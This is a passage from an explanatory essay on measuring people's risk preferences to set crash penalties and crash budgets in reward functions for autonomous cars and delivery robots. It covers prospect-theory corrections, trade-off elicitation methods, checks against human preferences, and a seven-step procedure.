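Loss aversion is the hardest distortion to classify. If a resident minds 400 injuries more because a form counts them from zero instead of from last year's total, the form has changed her answer. But she may also think that a company has a stronger duty not to injure people than to prevent injuries that others would cause, a moral view many people would defend. Oprea's results are consistent with a real dislike of losses. Among students with five times the usual incentives, apparent loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, so nearly half of it appeared only when people could really lose money.

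The extra safety that people demand from self-driving cars also reflects both what they value and errors in what they believe. A passenger who wants a larger safety margin because she can't brake is responding to a real loss of control. If she wants it because she believes the car crashes more often than it does, better information should change her answer.

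## Can the answers be corrected?

Designers can correct answers about risk, but only roughly. They can use a formula to undo the average effect of probability weighting and loss aversion, or ask questions that avoid both distortions. However, most of the evidence comes from choices about health and money. Correcting an answer that was never distorted also makes the machine less careful than the person wants.

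### Correcting an answer with a formula

*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes using prospect theory to interpret a person's answer and expected utility to decide what to recommend. The analyst works backwards from the distorted answer to the person's values, then bases the recommendation on those values without the distortions. For a machine, this means putting the person's real k into the reward function and leaving out γ and λ.

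The proposal was a response to a conflict between people's answers to two standard questions. A probability equivalent is the chance of success at which a gamble is exactly as good as a certain outcome. The indifference point q is the same measurement expressed as a chance of failure. A certainty equivalent is the certain outcome that is exactly as good as a given gamble. Under expected utility, both answers should imply the same value for the certain outcome, but probability equivalents tend to imply a higher one. For the parked car, that makes staying parked look too good and k too large.

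*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) shows the conflict in the answers of students in Murcia. The students compared two options: 24 years with a health problem, or a gamble that would lead to either 24 years in full health or death. The median student was indifferent when the chance of full health was 68 per cent. In a later session, each student saw the gamble again, at the probability that had made him or her indifferent, and said how many years with the health problem would be equally good. A consistent student would have answered 24, but the median answer was 27.

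Rewritten for the parked car, with staying parked as the reference point, the correction for a probability equivalent is

k = w⁺(1 − q) / (λ × w⁻(q)),

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses. If the person takes probabilities at face value and λ is 1, this is the familiar (1 − q)/q.

Suppose someone's indifference point is a 1 in 100 chance of a crash, which gives an uncorrected penalty of 99. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 curves give the 99 per cent chance of arriving a weight of 0.912 and the 1 per cent chance of crashing a weight of 0.0397. With λ = 2.25, the corrected penalty is 0.912 / (2.25 × 0.0397), or about 10.

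In the 2001 experiment, which analysed the answers of 48 people, correcting with the same average values removed the discrepancy between probability and certainty equivalents. The 2005 study was a harder test because it compared five ways of measuring the value of a health state, giving ten pairs of methods. Under expected utility, the difference was statistically significant for 6 to 9 of the ten pairs, depending on the health state and the number of years. Correcting with Tversky and Kahneman's values reduced that number to between 4 and 7. Using values fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to between 1 and 4, but the researchers had chosen those values to make the methods agree.

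The standard correction also went too far in some cases, and certainty equivalents then gave the higher values. Bleichrodt and colleagues suggest that these students overweighted small probabilities less than people in earlier studies had.

Measuring each person's distortions is an obvious improvement. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, did this with 99 students in Rotterdam, in sessions of about 55 minutes. They compared probability equivalents with time trade-offs, in which people say how many years in full health are as good as a longer life with a health problem. The two methods gave significantly different values before the answers were corrected for these distortions, but not afterwards.

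Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. In *The corrective approach for health utility measurement using time trade-off*, Richelshagen, Senn and colleagues (2023) therefore showed 66 German students their corrected and uncorrected values for three health states and asked which came closer to their preferences. For the mildest state, the correction had lowered the average value from 0.81 to 0.59, on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). Most students chose the uncorrected values, although the majority was statistically significant only for the mildest state. But when the students set the values themselves on a slider, they moved them in the same direction as the correction.

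The simplest reading is that the correction was in the right direction but too large. The study measured loss aversion with only three questions and got a median λ of 3.8, well above most estimates. Time trade-offs involve no probabilities, so the result is evidence about correcting for loss aversion, not probability weighting. In favour of the formula, *The predictive validity of prospect theory* (Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades, 2009) found that corrected values predicted people's rankings and choices better than uncorrected ones when the decisions involved risk.

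### Where the formula becomes dangerous

A crash budget concerns risks far below those in the experiments. The table shows three answers corrected with each of the two weighting curves and a λ of 2.25.

| Stated indifference point | Uncorrected k | Corrected with Tversky and Kahneman's curves | Corrected with Prelec's curve (γ = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 10 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 52 | 15 |
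| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 6,100 | 110 |

For a one-in-a-million risk, the corrected penalty depends mostly on which curve the designer picks. If a person ignores such a small risk, their answer would need to be corrected in the opposite direction.

Average values can also be badly wrong for an individual. If the person who answered 1 in 100 weights probabilities accurately and is not loss averse, her penalty is 99. The correction cuts it to 10, so the car will set out at crash risks of up to about 1 in 11. If she is loss averse but thinks of arriving as normal, loss aversion cancels out, and the corrected penalty should be about 24 with the same probability-weighting curve.

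Her λ may also depend on the question. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, list six features of experiments that make people look more loss averse. One is presenting the safe option as the status quo, as a question about a parked car does.

A corrected penalty is best treated as a second estimate alongside the uncorrected one rather than a replacement for it, particularly because an overcorrected penalty leads to crashes, while an uncorrected one mostly leads to lost trips.

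### Questions in which the weights cancel

Designers can also avoid needing a formula. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced the trade-off method, in which people compare two risky options instead of a risky option and a certain one.

Adapted to the delivery robots, it could work as follows. The company compares two versions of its software, whose results depend on whether the winter is icy. In a mild winter, version B loses 1,000 fewer deliveries than version A. The company asks a resident how many more deliveries B would have to lose in an icy winter for the two versions to be equally good, and she says 3,500. It then asks how many extra collisions in an icy winter would have the same effect, and she says 5. If s and t are the weights she gives to an icy and a mild winter, then

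s × 3,500 = t × 1,000

s × 5k = t × 1,000,

so 5k = 3,500 and k = 700. The company doesn't need to know s or t, or even the chance of an icy winter. Loss aversion cancels as well, because every outcome is a loss. The weights must stay the same in both questions, though, and under prospect theory they can depend on which outcome is worse. The icy winter should therefore be the worse one throughout.

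Wakker and Deneffe used the cancellation to measure how people value years of life. Participants chose between two operations without knowing which of two diseases they had. Their answers built a series that started at 6 years of life and rose in equally valuable steps. The average series was 6, 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. If 6 years has a value of 0 and the last point a value of 1, the second point has a value of 0.25. Twenty participants also gave probability equivalents for that point, and these averaged 0.535, more than twice as high.

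The method has drawbacks. Participants found it harder at first to compare two gambles, and the researchers had to drop 13 of 54 people from the life-years experiment. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so errors accumulate. If the errors are independent and equally large, the error in the ninth answer is about three times that in the first. The method also needs one more question than the usual methods to measure the same number of values.

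The robot example needs only two questions, so errors don't build up in this way. But the resident answers one in deliveries and the other in collisions, so a distortion that depends on the unit may not cancel out.

The original method cannot measure loss aversion because it handles gains and losses separately. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, solved this by finding the probabilities to which a person gives a weight of one half and using them to link gains to losses. Their procedure assumes no particular curve, but it is long. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2008), in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, shortened the task to 10 to 12 questions, which take about 15 minutes. They use one fixed probability for gains and its complement for losses, and estimate the weights of both along with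 how the person values money. No question depends on an earlier answer, but the method assumes a standard curve for how value grows with money.

The 2005 study may offer a simpler lesson. Its two methods that compared one gamble with another gave similar values under plain expected utility, without correction. The large discrepancies appeared when one option was certain, as staying parked is.

### Helping people give better answers

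Changes to wording have the best experimental support. In DeKay's experiment, describing both the good and the bad outcomes of each option more than halved the framing effect. Perceived risk also changes with the number format, so a designer should use the same denominator throughout. This keeps comparisons fair, but the designer still won't know which format produces the right level of concern.

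Designers can sometimes avoid small probabilities by asking about totals. A collision risk of 1 in 5,000 per delivery is hard to judge, but a service making 90,000 deliveries a year at that rate would have about 18 collisions. Some collisions are then almost certain, so respondents have little chance to overweight or ignore a rare event. This doesn't work for a disaster expected once in 1,000 years, which remains improbable over any period that residents care about.

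Simulated experience is a limited remedy and may replace one distortion with another. Someone would have to watch about 3,000 simulated trips to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a crash that happens on 1 in 1,000 trips. A designer could instead show 10,000 trips with exactly 10 crashes, so that chance doesn't affect how many crashes people see. But in the sampling experiments, people who had seen accurate frequencies still chose differently from people who had read the odds.

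Asking in several ways at least exposes inconsistent answers. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction formula for cases where the analyst can't resolve the biases by talking with the person. When Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out conflicts, participants changed their gambles nearly half the time. Richelshagen and colleagues cite a study in which people who reconsidered their health values moved them in the direction the correction predicts. Pointing out an inconsistency can change an answer, but it doesn't always resolve the conflict.

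Simply warning people about a bias may do less, since reading about overconfidence did not detectably change the safety people demanded from self-driving cars.

Group deliberation has the weakest support of these changes. The people who revised their gambles worked alone, so their revisions are poor evidence of what a citizens' panel would do. Discussion could bring out concerns about consent or fairness that a form misses, but the first figure someone mentions could also anchor everyone else's answers. A designer who holds a discussion should collect private answers before and after it, to see whether people changed their answers for better reasons or only to match the group.

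### Checking the finished objective

The designer can convert the number back into a rate of harm and ask people whether they accept it, whatever method produced the number. Knox and colleagues did this when they turned crash penalties into kilometres per crash, and the Philadelphia officials could have seen their 10 to 1 ratio as a number of false alarms. Most residents can't interpret "k = 700", but they can reject "90,000 deliveries and 18 collisions a year". Framing can also affect their reaction, so the description should include the lost deliveries as well as the collisions.

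The designer should run this check on a range of values for k. Suppose residents say that a delivery and no delivery are equally good at a collision risk of 1 in 1,000. Without correction, k is about 1,000, and the two corrected estimates are about 52 and 15. In the city with three kinds of route, the robots' behaviour changes only when k passes 200, 2,000 or 20,000. Only the first of these thresholds lies between 15 and 1,000, so the choice of estimate affects only whether the robots use the rush-hour crossings.

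A more exact estimate of γ might not settle that decision, but the company can settle it by asking residents directly. Using the crossings would add 10,000 deliveries and 50 collisions a year. If residents refuse this trade, k must be above 200, and it no longer matters whether it is 300 or 900. If they accept, the robots can use every route.

Designers can also check a reward function against people's preferences between examples of behaviour. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how closely the two agree, from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. If there are no ties, it is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, all divided by the total number of pairs. For example, agreement on 12 of 15 pairs gives (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

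In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether this score helps designers. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences. All could see the total reward that their weights gave each example, and six also saw the score. Landers trained on the finished reward functions reached the pad in an average of 63 per cent of attempts when the practitioner had seen the score, and 20 per cent when they had not. Practitioners who saw the score reported a 30 per cent lower workload, but they still changed the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 for the others.

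With so few participants, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A high score shows only that the reward function matches the expert's preferences, including any bias in them. Examples with known outcomes also may not determine a crash penalty. If every pair compares a crash with a safe landing, any large enough penalty will score 1.

Muslimani and colleagues also developed a way to train a reward model on a smoothed version of the score. They prove that, in the limit where the smoothing disappears, wrong labels don't change the best reward function as long as each pair has less than a 50 per cent chance of being mislabelled. Random slips can meet this condition, but a consistent bias may not. For example, the person who overweighted a 1 per cent crash risk usually chose to keep the car parked, although driving was better by her own values, so most of her labels for that choice would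 be wrong.

### A procedure for setting a crash budget

The following order puts the cheapest safeguards first and uses formulas only as a check.

1. Define d. The designer specifies which crashes count, over what period and how many trips, and tells respondents that the figure is a ceiling. This step rests on arithmetic, because the same number means different things on different scales.

2. Estimate what the machine would do under several budgets. For the delivery robots, the main options are 60,000 deliveries with 3 collisions, 90,000 with 18, and 100,000 with 68. Respondents can then see what a strict limit costs. The case for this is strong in principle, but it lacks a direct trial with crash budgets.

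3. Ask the people affected, including pedestrians, to choose between these outcomes. Experiments support describing each option completely. The evidence for using yearly totals is indirect, since the seat-belt study showed that a longer period changes people's answers but not that it improves them.

4. Ask again in another form, such as a trade-off question, and return any conflict with the best reason for each answer. Experiments with gambles show that many people will revise their choices, and that many won't.

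5. Where an answer depended on a stated probability of at least 1 per cent, calculate a corrected figure as a second estimate. The evidence from health is mixed. Below 1 per cent, the designer should keep the original answer and report a wide range.

6. Simulate the machine at both ends of the range. If its behaviour differs, ask about that difference and set d from the reply. Residents who accept 18 collisions a year but refuse 68 have given the company a budget of 18. This needs no psychological theory, only reasonably accurate crash estimates.

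7. Show people the resulting trips and crashes, and let them reject the budget before the machine goes into service. Knox and colleagues' audit demonstrates that converting a penalty into a crash rate can expose an absurd one, and the lunar lander study offers limited evidence that feedback on preferences helps designers. Neither tested whether the public would catch a budget that was only moderately wrong.
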